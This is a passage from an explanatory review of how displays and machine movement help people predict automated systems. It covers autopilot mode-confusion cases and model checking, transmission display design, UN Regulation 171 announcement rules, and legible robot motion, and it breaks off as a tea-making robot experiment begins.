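Suppose an aircraft is climbing towards 5,000 feet with its autopilot in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb. The pilot may also have armed altitude capture, so that mode is not yet active but will take over and level the aircraft off when it gets close to the selected altitude. If capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing.

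| State | Original label | Label once the aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Repaired label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, capture armed | Vertical speed | Altitude capture | Vertical speed, capture armed |
| Climbing, capture not armed | Vertical speed | Vertical speed | Vertical speed |

The original display fails the condition because it gives both states the same label, even though the same event then leads to different labels. The altimeter doesn't help, since both aircraft climb at the same rate until one starts to level off. Adding "capture armed" to the first label distinguishes the two states, so the pilot can tell in advance which aircraft will stop climbing.

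An ambiguous display may have contributed to the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification* (Feary, 2007) describes a probable explanation, though the true cause may never be known. The crew had armed the inertial navigation system, but the conditions for it to engage were not met, and the display looked the same whether the mode was armed or engaged.

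### When the display was right and the pilot was still surprised

In 1995 Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, published a case that at first looks like the autopilot example. It was one of five altitude deviations that researchers observed when NASA put twenty-two airline crews through two-hour simulated flights. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells it in detail.

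The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after abandoning a landing, and air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered altitude capture mode by itself, which disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of capture mode, and with the capture setting disarmed, nothing would stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

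As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, roughly 500 feet too high. He noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it, since altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. *Altitude deviations*, an analysis of ten pilot reports of errors during altitude changes, treats the cockpit as a system that can detect and correct its own errors but occasionally fails to.

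The display correctly showed the autopilot entering altitude capture. One window changed to show the new mode, and another, which had shown that capture was armed, went blank. In Rushby's simplified description, the autopilot's state consists only of the current mode and whether capture is armed, so the display met both requirements. *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a short timeline of the case, adds that the pilot had looked at the mode display before he reached for the wheel, and the mode changed while his hand was moving.

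An extra label would therefore not have helped much. To find this kind of problem, an analyst has to examine how the pilot mentally groups the machine's states. In Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, the pilot's mental model has three states: a capture is active, no capture is active, or the aircraft is holding its altitude. The autopilot has four, because an active capture can be armed and waiting, or the autopilot can already be flying the level-off.

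The pilot's model merges the two states, which would be harmless only if they responded alike. If he selects vertical speed while capture is armed, the aircraft will still level off, but if he selects it during the level-off, the aircraft will climb without limit. His mental model therefore fails the display condition, even though the screen passes it, because it gives one label to two states that respond differently to the same event.

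### Letting a computer search for surprises

Researchers can automate this comparison with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach. Rushby used a model checker called Murφ. He described the autopilot as a set of rules and added a variable for whether the pilot believes a capture is active. He required this variable to be true exactly when capture was armed or the autopilot was in altitude capture. Murφ tried the rules in every order and found Palmer's scenario in 0.24 seconds on a computer from the late 1990s.

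Repairing the autopilot proved harder than finding the fault, because the first two changes each left or created another surprise.

| Change to the autopilot | Events that still cause a surprise | What the pilot gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Arm capture, near the altitude, select vertical speed | Expects to level off, but the aircraft climbs on |
| Keep capture armed until the aircraft holds its altitude | Arm capture, press altitude hold | Thinks capture is still armed |
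| Also stop the altitude hold button from disarming capture | Arm capture, near the altitude, press the capture button again | Thinks the capture is cancelled, but the aircraft still levels off |
| Also ignore the capture button during the level-off | None found | |

Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same case by hand, proposed the first repair. They warned that the repair might violate other goals, but they did not report the surprise that Murφ found. This is a good reason to automate the search, even for a system this small. Rushby stresses, however, that he doesn't know whether his rules match a real DC-9 or MD-88. Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, also used Murφ to analyse an automation surprise.

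The last repair is less complete than "none found" suggests. Its rule makes the button do nothing during the level-off, and it applies to the pilot's belief as well as to the autopilot, so the modelled pilot knows that the button has no effect. A real pilot who presses it and thinks he has cancelled the capture would still be surprised.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule called "whoops" that can flip the pilot's belief at any time. Murφ immediately found many errors. He then added a light that shows when capture is armed and had the modelled pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief could still be wrong between actions, but it was right after each one, so she could predict what her own inputs would do without having to remember the mode.

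### Running the machine and the user's model together

Heymann and Degani turned the same comparison into a general method and demonstrated it on a car's transmission. The transmission has eight internal states: three torque levels in low speed (L1, L2 and L3), two in medium (M1 and M2) and three in high (H1, H2 and H3). The driver changes speed by pushing a lever up or down, while the transmission changes torque level automatically. The driver needs to know which speed she is in and which one comes next, but has no direct use for the torque levels.

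The analyst draws one diagram of the machine and another of the user's model, much as Lee and Seppelt did for cruise control, and sorts the machine's states into the three speeds. The user's model contains what a driver would know from the display and the manual. The analyst starts both at the same point and lets the machine run. Each event moves the machine to its next state, and also updates the user's model if the display shows the event. At every step, the analyst records the machine's actual state together with the state in the user's model.

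The search covers every pair of states that the machine and the user's model can reach together, and looks for two kinds of problem. In an error state, the user's model indicates the wrong speed. In a blocking state, the machine can make a displayed change that the user's model has no rule for. If neither occurs, the display and the manual are correct for the task.

The obvious display, with three labels for low, medium and high, doesn't give a driver enough information when it reads "low". It shows that label for L1, L2 and L3, but pushing the lever up selects medium speed from L1 or L2 and high speed from L3, so she can't tell which she will get.

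A designer might try to fix this by splitting low speed in two in the driver's model, but this also fails. The model starts in LOW-1, where pushing the lever should give medium speed. After an automatic up-shift, it moves to LOW-2, where pushing the lever should give high speed. But after one automatic up-shift the transmission is only in L2, so the driver pushes the lever expecting high speed and gets medium. The search finds this mismatch as the pair (M1, High).

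Heymann and Degani then show how to derive a correct display. Their procedure lists every pair of states and marks the pairs whose states belong to different speeds, since these can never share a label. It then marks any pair that a single event could turn into a marked pair, and repeats this until no new pairs are marked. For example, pushing the lever up turns L2 into a medium state and L3 into a high one, so they can't share a label. The same push turns both L1 and L2 into medium states, but an automatic up-shift turns them into L2 and L3, which are already marked, so they need separate labels too.

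The smallest correct display has five labels: L1, L2, L3, medium and high. It hides the torque levels in medium and high speed because they never affect which speed comes next. In a more abstract example, the procedure reduces a machine with nine states and 25 transitions to a user's model with five states and 16 transitions.

A display that distinguishes L1, L2 and L3 may give some drivers more information than they need. With a lamp that is lit only while the transmission is in L3, the driver could predict what the next push of the lever would do. She would need to distinguish L1 from L2 only if she wanted to predict further ahead or had to track the automatic shifts in her head. The right number of labels therefore depends on how far ahead the user has to predict and whether she can look again before she acts.

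There may be more than one smallest display, and Heymann and Degani leave the choice between them to designers. They also acknowledge that the results may not be intuitive. In the nine-state example, one machine state belongs to two states of the user's model, so a user could think of the same configuration in two ways, depending on how the machine got there.

### Counting vulnerabilities

A full search requires a model of the user as well as the machine. Feary's analyses need only a prototype of the machine and its interface, which a software tool checks for five features that tend to cause trouble:

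- Moded inputs are controls that do different things in different modes.
- Armed behaviours need a further condition to be met after the user acts.
- Automatic behaviours start without any action by the user.
- Inhibited inputs are user actions that have no effect.
- Similar feedback means that the interface displays more than one behaviour in the same way.

Prediction is especially difficult when moded inputs are combined with similar feedback. If a button does different things in two modes that look the same, the display doesn't carry enough information for the user to predict what the button will do. Labeling each mode differently makes the button predictable, though it may still be annoying. The dead capture button in Rushby's last repair would count as an inhibited input.

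Feary tested the analyses on eighteen pilots, who used prototypes of a video recorder's remote control and an airliner autopilot. He paused the simulation and asked the pilots to choose the next behaviour from a list. For the autopilot, the number of vulnerabilities the tool had found had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how hard the pilots found each question. Its correlation with difficulty in completing autopilot tasks was weaker, at 0.53, and was not significant at the 5 percent level.

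That difference makes sense, because a pilot can complete a task by trial and error without being able to say what the autopilot will do next. But the result for prediction is based on only four questions, because the experimenter dropped two of the original six, partly because the prototype was not realistic enough for pilots to answer them. The tool also gives every vulnerability the same weight, so a mode that engages a moment after the pilot arms it counts as much as one that waits ten minutes. The analyses look useful for finding places to investigate, but there is too little evidence to rank designs by their scores.

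### Measuring what a user can reconstruct

State machines suit systems that jump between modes. For systems that change continuously, such as a power grid or a moving robot, *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) proposes a user information index, which is the number of independent dimensions of the system's state that a user can reconstruct and predict from the display. The paper assumes that the user can work out how fast each reading is changing, how fast that rate is changing, and so on.

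In a linear system, the state *x* changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the control input. Each gauge shows a quantity *sx*, where *s* is a row of numbers. The rows *s*, *sA*, *sA*² and so on give the gauge's reading and its successive rates of change, until the control input affects those rates directly. The index is the rank of the matrix made from these rows for all the gauges on the display, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others.

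One example is a robot that moves along a line and has a camera that turns separately. Its state has four parts: position, speed, acceleration and camera heading. The user has to keep the speed above a minimum. A display carries enough information for this task if adding a speed gauge would not raise the display's index, because that means the user can already work out the speed.

| Gauges on the display | Index | Index with a speed gauge added | Enough for the task? |
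|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | No |
| Camera heading | 1 | 3 | No |
| Position and camera heading | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Acceleration does not give the user enough information for prediction, because she would have to know the starting speed and add up the acceleration over time to find the current speed. Twelve of the fifteen possible combinations of gauges do provide enough information.

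The method then chooses the smallest display that passes and has a high enough index for the user's level of trust. The minimum index is higher for users with little trust in the automation, on the presumption that more information would help them. At the lowest level of trust, the robot's display must have an index of 4, which position and camera heading are enough to reach. The task no longer affects the choice at this level, because the user must be able to reconstruct everything.

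The index overestimates what people can do. It counts the robot's acceleration as known to a user who watches a position gauge, though most people would struggle to judge acceleration by eye. Vinod and colleagues say they deal only with the content of a display and assume that designers will present it in a usable form. A high index means that the information is available in principle, but a speed gauge might still be better than a position gauge for a user who needs to know the speed.

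### What the proofs leave out

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) describes formal verification as a way to prove mathematically whether a suitably scaled model of a system has a desirable property. The proof applies to the real machine only if the model is accurate. A specification may also leave open what the machine does. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) analyses a driver-facing system and reports 23 transitions where the specification allowed more than one result. Two products built from that specification could behave differently, and a display that was correct for one might be wrong for the other. The paper also reports 52 transitions with at least one ambiguity in the interface.

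The proofs also assume that the user sees the label. Rushby's forgetful pilot is safe because she checks the light before every action, but real pilots often fail to look at mode indications. He notes that his approach does not address excessive demands on an operator's attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model.

Recall is a serious problem in practice. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation had behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, 19 to 86 percent of the answers were complete and correct. If a proof relies on a rule that only a fifth of pilots can explain, it won't hold for many of the others. One of the extensions Rushby suggests is to replace the ideal user's model with one that leaves out rarely used rules and run the search again.

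A user who sees every label and knows every rule still has to predict the events, as the driver of the lane-changing car had to predict the traffic. The pilot can tell from the repaired autopilot display that the aircraft will level off if it nears 5,000 feet with capture armed, but not whether a controller will first clear her to 9,000.

A user may also need to know when an event will happen. The state machines described here put events in order but do not represent time. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation that does. In Palmer's case, if the captain had turned the wheel two tenths of a second earlier, capture would still have been armed, and under the autopilot's rules the aircraft would have levelled off at 5,000 feet.

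## Which cues on a display show what the system will do next?

The main cues are mode labels, target values, predicted paths, countdowns, lists of pending steps, announcements, margins to a limit, and stated confidence in a forecast. Some cover the next few seconds and others the next several hours. They also differ in what they show the user. For example, a set speed on a car's dashboard shows the driver a goal, but not whether the car can hold that speed through the next bend.

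### Active and armed modes

An active mode label shows which rules the system is following now. It helps users predict what the system will do only if they know those rules, and the captain of Asiana flight 214 didn't know the relevant rule for HOLD mode. An armed label shows which mode will take over next. On a Boeing 777, pilots see both in a strip on the main flight display, with active modes in green and armed ones in smaller white letters underneath. If "LOC" appears in white during an approach, the aircraft will turn to line up with the runway when it reaches the localizer, a radio beam along the runway's centreline.

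An armed mode engages only when its condition is met, which may happen in ten seconds or never, and the pilot can't tell which from the label. On Korean Air Lines flight 007, the armed mode probably never engaged.

Car displays have similar labels. UN Regulation 171 covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible. The original version, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), divides stand-by into passive mode, when the system can become active, and inactive mode, when something prevents it. The list of information that carmakers must show the driver includes whether the system is active or on stand-by, but not which kind of stand-by. A driver who sees only "stand-by" therefore can't tell whether the car is ready to start steering. The autopilot display that left out "capture armed" had the same fault.

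### Target values

A target value shows a goal. If an aircraft is at 3,000 feet and the selected altitude is 5,000, the pilot can infer that it will climb and then level off, as long as the active mode pursues that target. The target doesn't show how fast the aircraft will climb or what it will do afterwards. It can also mislead if someone set it for a different purpose, which is why the Asiana aircraft began to climb when its crew wanted to descend.

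Some targets change without any action by the user. Under Regulation 171, a car's maximum speed comes either from the driver's setting or from the speed limit the car has detected. If a driver sets 90 km/h where the limit is 100 and the limit rises to 110, the car must stay at 90 because her setting is still lower. If the limit falls to 80, the car must lower its maximum to 80 by itself. It must also alert her with a sound or vibration when the limit changes, but she can switch this signal off permanently. If she does, she has to watch the displayed speed limit as well as her own setting. The car may also misread a road sign and slow down for a limit that doesn't exist.

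### Planned paths and trend lines

A line on a map can show either a plan or an extrapolation. An airliner's navigation display draws the programmed route ahead of the aircraft, which the flight computer would follow and which may cover several hours of flight. A 777 can also show a short curved line through the positions it will reach in 30, 60 and 90 seconds if its speed and rate of turn stay the same. A pilot who is about to roll out of a turn therefore knows that the aircraft will not follow the curve.

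The route can also mislead when the pilot selects a heading, because the aircraft flies that heading while the route stays on the screen. She has to read the mode label to know that the aircraft isn't following the line. The map shows the route from above, so it is less helpful for the vertical path, which pilots in Sarter and Woods's study struggled to picture.

Driving systems plan over much shorter distances. Tesla's driver-assistance software, for example, draws its intended path as a line on the car's central screen. If the line bends left around a parked van, the driver can infer that the car has found a way past it. But the software may redraw the line whenever traffic moves, so the part nearest the car deserves the most trust. (Some robots project their path onto the floor instead, where bystanders can see it.)

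### Countdowns

A countdown shows when something will happen, but the driver still has to know what happens at zero and whether anything could stop it. A five-second countdown to a lane change is only a forecast, because another car may close the gap with two seconds left. Countdowns are more reliable for events that depend on a clock.

Regulation 171 contains a sequence of this kind for inattentive drivers. In the original version, a car travelling faster than 10 km/h must ask the driver to look at the road within five seconds of her looking away, and must issue a stronger request within three more seconds. If she still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop within another ten seconds, or 18 seconds at most after she looked away. Carmakers may shorten or skip stages, so a driver who has learned the timing in one car could be wrong about the next, and a visible countdown would help her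 more than memory.

### Lists of pending steps

A list of pending steps shows the order of future actions and can cover actions further ahead than most other cues. Pilots can page through the remaining waypoints of a programmed route, and some AI agents show a written plan before they start work. The list shows a goal and a way of reaching it, but usually not how long each step will take or what would make the system abandon the plan.

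A list can also be too long or take too little account of the situation. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes Qantas flight 32 in 2010, when an engine of an Airbus A380 failed after takeoff and debris damaged many other systems. The crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts. The aircraft's monitoring system repeatedly prompted them to complete the same actions, even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. They found a workable plan for landing only after they set the remaining actions aside and worked out which systems were still usable.

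The items on that list were tasks for the crew, so this isn't direct evidence about displays of a machine's own plans. But it suggests that after a failure, people may need to see what a system can still do more than they need a list of everything that has gone wrong. In the simpler case where a fault disables only some of a car's features, Regulation 171 requires the display to show the driver either which features remain or which are lost.

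### Pending and active intentions

Software agents can also show their tasks while they work. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) developed a framework for agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions, where an intention is a desire the agent is acting on. In the programming language they started from, an agent dropped an intention whether it succeeded or failed, so an observer couldn't tell which had happened. Their version labels each task as pending, active, successful or failed.

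The framework also estimates progress by counting steps. Suppose an agent can do a task with either a two-action plan or a three-action plan. The request and the choice of plan each count as a step, so the plans have four and five steps. When the agent reaches the first action of the shorter plan, it is at step three of four, so its progress is 75 percent. If that action fails and the agent switches to the longer plan, it is at step two of five, and its progress falls to 40 percent.

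In one example, a drone retrieves an object by one of three flight paths. If a sensor fails, it returns to base. If the engine fails, it lands, parks, and then sends its coordinates to a human teammate so that she can fetch it.

The label "pending" means that the drone has received a task but hasn't started it. This helps the teammate predict its behavior only a little, because she doesn't know when it will start. "Active" is more useful if she also knows the plan, since she can then work out the next step. But all three flight paths have the same starting condition, so she couldn't tell from the label and the rules which one the drone would take. The progress figure helps her judge roughly how much work is left, but she can't convert the percentage into minutes, because takeoff counts as one step and so does flying the whole route. The fall from 75 to 40 percent shows a setback only after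 it has happened.

None of these labels shows what the drone will do if its engine fails. The rule for that is in the agent's library of plans, so the user would have to learn it beforehand or see it on the display. The message with the coordinates appears after the drone has parked. Archibald and colleagues call their property observability, which suits most of what the framework shows. To support prediction better, the framework could also show the next action, the chosen flight path and the fallback if that path fails.

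Researchers used model checking to prove several properties of the drone example, including that a completed task always ends up with the label "successful". The proofs show that the labels are accurate in the model, which a display needs, but they do not test how well people predict from the labels. The researchers propose a survey to find out what people most need to observe.

### Announcements

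An announcement describes one upcoming action, such as a lane change to the left. It usually covers only the next few seconds, but it can help users predict further ahead if it includes the reason, such as "passing truck".

The rules on announcements in Regulation 171 have changed quickly. The original version, in force since September 2024, called for information at least three seconds before a manoeuvre that the car starts itself, where possible, but left most other requirements for such manoeuvres blank. The UN forum that adopts vehicle rules later voted for a supplement, apparently to this version, that removes the references to these manoeuvres to prevent misinterpretation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

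A revised version has been binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It consists of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (UNECE, 2024), with changes that delegates made before adopting it. The proposal replaces three seconds with "sufficient notice" for the driver to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic, taking into account how complicated the manoeuvre is and how many other road users are present. The car may give less notice if a collision is imminent or if the message would conflict with information about a manoeuvre already under way.

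The announcement must be visual, and the car's direction indicators don't count. This makes sense because the indicator is the first stage of the lane-change procedure, so it can't warn the driver before the procedure begins. It also flashes the same way whether the car is passing a truck or taking an exit. For lane changes, the car must add another kind of signal, such as a sound or vibration, unless it has determined that the driver saw the visual one. The display must also show whether the car can start manoeuvres by itself in its current mode or needs the driver to start or confirm them, so the driver knows about this ability well before any particular lane change.

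A fixed three seconds is easy to test and to learn, but it doesn't suit every situation. A car travels 108 metres in that time at 130 km/h, but only 42 at 50 km/h. Requiring "sufficient notice" can fit the traffic better, but it lets the carmaker choose the timing, which it must then explain to the approval authority. The proposal also says only that the car "shall aim to" give this notice, a phrase the regulation uses for requirements that may not always be achievable.

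A UN committee adopted a further revision in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries have six months to object once they receive notice of an amendment, so it can't take effect before December. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) warns that the new rules clear the way for risky technology. They allow cars to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all types of road. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative was also concerned that these assistance systems might come too close to automated driving systems, which can allow the driver to stop paying attention. A driver who no longer starts or confirms a manoeuvre depends more on the announcement to know that it is coming.

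### Margins to a limit

A margin display shows how close a system is to the limit of what it can do. The need for one is clearest in the wing-icing case, where the autopilot silently applies more and more correction to keep the wings level. This hides the roll that would normally alert the pilots.

Suppose the autopilot can apply up to 20 units of correction. It is now using 12, and the figure is rising by 4 a minute. If *L* is the limit, *x* the current correction and *r* its rate of increase, the time left is

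(*L* − *x*) / *r* = (20 − 12) / 4 = 2 minutes.

A gauge that showed the correction, its limit and its recent rise would let the pilot anticipate this. She could slow the rise by leaving the icing conditions, or take over while the aircraft was still easy to fly.

Designers often add an alarm at a fixed threshold instead. Suppose it sounds at 16 units. If the correction rises by 4 units a minute, the pilot gets one minute of warning before the autopilot reaches its limit. If ice builds up and the correction rises by only half a unit a minute, she gets eight minutes and may leave the icing conditions long before the limit is reached. At 16 units a minute, she gets only 15 seconds. A gust could also push the correction past 16 briefly when the aircraft has no lasting problem. No single threshold gives the right amount of warning in all these cases. Lowering it causes more false alarms, and raising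 it gives pilots less time.

Jalaeian and colleagues mention marathon runners, whose resting heart rates can be low enough to set off hospital alarms constantly. A nurse who can see a runner's usual heart rate next to the current one can tell from that context that the alarm threshold doesn't suit this patient.

A warning light can also leave the user to work out what a fault will lead to. On American Airlines flight 1400 in 2007, a cockpit light came on because an engine's starter valve had stuck open. The pilots weren't sure how to interpret it. Moments later, the engine fire alarm sounded and appeared to surprise the first officer. According to Mosier and colleagues, he hadn't anticipated that an open valve could cause a fire.

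A margin display is accurate only if the rate stays the same, and it can include only limits that the system can detect. Regulation 171 requires cars to inform the driver in good time when they detect that they are approaching a limit. The original version also lets carmakers declare limits that the car can't detect, as long as they document them and justify why this is safe. A driver could see a comfortable margin while about to cross one of these undetectable limits.

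### Stated confidence

A display can also show how likely its forecast is to be right. A driver who sees "lane change likely" can prepare without assuming that it will happen. The message is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. If the display showed an 80 percent chance on 40 occasions, the car should have changed lanes on about 32 of them. If it changed lanes on only 20, the displayed chance was too high.

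Users can check calibration more easily if the display keeps its past forecasts. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing current data against future expectations, partly so that users can see how well projections match reality. They also suggest highlighting the past data behind a forecast and how the forecast has changed over time. If the predicted time of a lane change has jumped between five and thirty seconds in the last minute, the driver has a reason to distrust the forecast even if the display gives no percentage. Calibration in ordinary traffic may not carry over to unusual conditions. A car with mud on its cameras could show high confidence in a lane change because it has failed to detect a motorcycle in the next lane.

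### The cues compared

| Cue | What the user can infer | How far ahead | What it conveys | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active mode | Which rules apply now | Until the mode changes | Goals, abilities and limits, if she knows the rules | She may not know an exception |
| Armed mode | Which mode will take over | Until its condition is met | Next goal | The condition may never be met |
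| Target value | Where the system is heading | Until it reaches the target | Goal | The target may change, or have been set for another purpose |
| Planned path | The intended route | Seconds in a car, hours in an aircraft | Goal | The system may not be following it |
| Trend line | Where current motion leads | Seconds to a few minutes | Direction and rate of change | It is wrong once the motion changes |
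| Countdown | When an event is due | Seconds to minutes | Timing | A change in conditions may stop it |
| Pending steps | The order of actions | Minutes to hours | Goal and method | The plan may change, and steps differ in length |
| Announcement | The next manoeuvre | Usually seconds | Immediate goal | The system may cancel it |
| Margin | How much capacity is left | Depends on the rate of change | Limit | It leaves out limits that the system can't detect |
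| Stated confidence | How far to rely on a forecast | As far as the forecast | Limit of the system's knowledge | The system may be overconfident |

Few of these cues directly show what a system can do. Users mostly have to learn that from training or a manual, although a display can remind them which features are currently available. The cues work better in combination. For example, an armed mode shows what will happen, and a trend line can show roughly when the condition that triggers it will be met.

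### How far ahead to show

A display should forecast far enough ahead for the user to act. Before a lane change, the driver needs time to look at the display, check the mirror, and cancel the manoeuvre if necessary. A longer forecast gives the driver more time but is more likely to change. The display could therefore show the next lane change in detail and mark a motorway exit ten minutes away with only a small symbol.

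The form of the cue also depends on how uncertain the situation is. Jalaeian and colleagues suggest numbers, icons and messages that pop up when needed for simple situations with little uncertainty, and graphs and other continuous displays that are always present for complex and uncertain ones. Following this advice, a car can use an arrow to show that it will turn into a driveway, but a pilot dealing with ice needs a gauge she can follow from the beginning.

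Carmakers have good reason to keep dashboard forecasts short enough to read at a glance, or to use sound for some of them. When a car checks whether its driver is looking at the road, the original version of Regulation 171 doesn't count the dashboard as relevant to the driving task. A driver who studied a detailed map of the car's plans for five seconds would get a request to look up.

### How to mark a plan as provisional

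Users need to know whether the system has committed to an action or is only considering it. On Boeing's navigation displays, the active route is a solid magenta line. If a pilot edits the route, the change appears as a dashed white line until she confirms it, so she can see where the new route would go without mistaking it for the active one.

A car may delay or cancel a maneuver even after the driver has approved it. Under the original version of Regulation 171, a car may ask the driver to approve a lane change, but once she does, it still must not start unless the target lane is clear and the reason for the change still exists, among other conditions. A display that switched from "change lanes?" to "changing lanes" as soon as she pressed the button would mislead her, and "waiting for a gap" would be more accurate.

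The system should also clearly show when it cancels a planned manoeuvre, since a driver who expects the car to pull out may keep waiting for it. The regulation requires a visual signal plus a sound or vibration when the car suppresses a lane change. The UNECE proposal adds that if traffic forces the car to stop mid-manoeuvre, the driver should be told whether it will start again.

### When to announce

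An early announcement gives the user more time to object, but the plan may change before the system carries it out. If a car announces every lane change it plans and cancels half of them, the driver may stop paying attention to the announcements. If it waits until the plan is final, she may not have time to check the mirror. One solution is to announce in two stages, with an unobtrusive symbol when the car starts looking for a gap and a sound when it has selected one.

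When a car has several messages to show at once, Regulation 171 requires it to rank them by urgency and give safety messages the highest priority. Suppose a car is about to announce a lane change to the left and then detects that the lane markings end in 300 metres. It should show the message about the markings first, because the driver may have to take the wheel, while the lane change can wait.

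## How can a machine's movement reveal where it is going?

People can tell where a machine is going when its movement is a sensible way to reach one goal and a poor way to reach any other. The most direct route often doesn't reveal the goal early on, because routes to different goals can start out the same. A robot can show its goal sooner by taking a slightly roundabout path, or by adding a signal such as a light, speech or an arrow projected onto the floor.

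### Predictable and legible movement

Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. If the hand moves straight toward the cup, an observer who doesn't know the target may have to wait until it has almost arrived to tell which cup it is reaching for, since a straight reach for the other cup would look much the same at first. If the hand swings out to the right, the observer can tell sooner, but the movement will look odd to someone who already knew the target and expected a straight reach.

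Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Careful handwriting in a private diary would be legible but not predictable, because nobody expects people to make that effort when they aren't writing for others.

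This meaning of "predictable" is narrower than the usual one in human factors. If an observer can infer from a legible reach which cup the robot will take, she can foresee its next action, so the robot has become more predictable to her in the broader sense.

### Inferring a goal from part of a movement

The model of Dragan and colleagues assumes that people expect a robot to act efficiently. A cost function defines efficiency, for example by giving longer or jerkier paths a higher cost. At any point in the movement, an observer can ask how much the robot would have wasted so far if it were heading for a particular goal:

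extra cost = cost so far + cheapest remaining route to the goal − cheapest route to the goal from the start.

The probability of goal *G* is then

*P*(*G* | movement so far) ∝ *P*(*G*) × exp(−extra cost of *G*),

where *P*(*G*) is its prior probability, or how likely the observer thought it was before the robot moved. Dividing by the total for all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the example with two cups, suppose that both are equally likely and that the cheapest route to either costs 10 units of effort. Partway through the reach, the figures might be:

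| Reach | Cup | Cost so far | Cheapest remaining route | Extra cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Intended | 2.0 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Direct | Other | 2.0 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Exaggerated | Intended | 3.2 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Exaggerated | Other | 3.2 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.08 |

For the direct reach, exp(−0.2) is 0.82 and exp(−1.6) is 0.20, so the intended cup has a probability of 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.20), or about 0.80. The exaggerated reach is a less efficient way to get to the intended cup, but a far less efficient way to get to the other one, which raises the probability to 0.92.

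The exaggerated reach has a path cost of at least 10.5 units, compared with 10.2 for the direct one. In the model, a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, so an observer who knew the goal would consider the exaggerated reach only about three-quarters as likely as the direct one (exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.74).

The observer's prior expectations also affect the prediction. If the observer thinks the other cup is three times as likely because the robot usually takes it, the direct reach raises the probability of the intended cup to only 0.57. The exaggerated reach brings it back up to 0.80.

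### Finding a legible path

The model scores a whole movement for legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal along the path, giving more weight to the early part. A program starts with the most efficient path and adjusts it little by little to raise the score. These adjustments bend the path away from the other cup, and bend it more when the cups are closer together, even though the program has no explicit instruction to exaggerate.

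Exaggerating the movement doesn't always help. If three cups stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, a bend to either side points towards the wrong cup, so the most legible path is also the most predictable one. The program may also steer the hand closer to an obstacle than people would expect, if that helps them tell which goal it is heading for.

### Tests with video

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) describe the original experiment in full in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two objects. The character was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person with the head cropped out so that gaze would not reveal the target. Each character had two paths, one that the model scored as more predictable and one that it scored as more legible.

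Participants who knew the goal in advance drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. The more predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average. The difference was clear for the dot but absent for HERB. The paper also counts the result for the human character as support, but the printed p-value of 0.28 would not be significant and may be a misprint.

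Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, and random guessing would have scored about 2.5.

Both results support the distinction, but the choice of path explained only about 2 percent of the variation in each measure. This may be partly because HERB's two paths had similar legibility scores in the model, 0.67 and 0.63.

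### Making tea with a robot

In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested the idea with 18 people who filled tea orders alongside a real robot (*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*). The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one it was reaching for in order to collect the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins.

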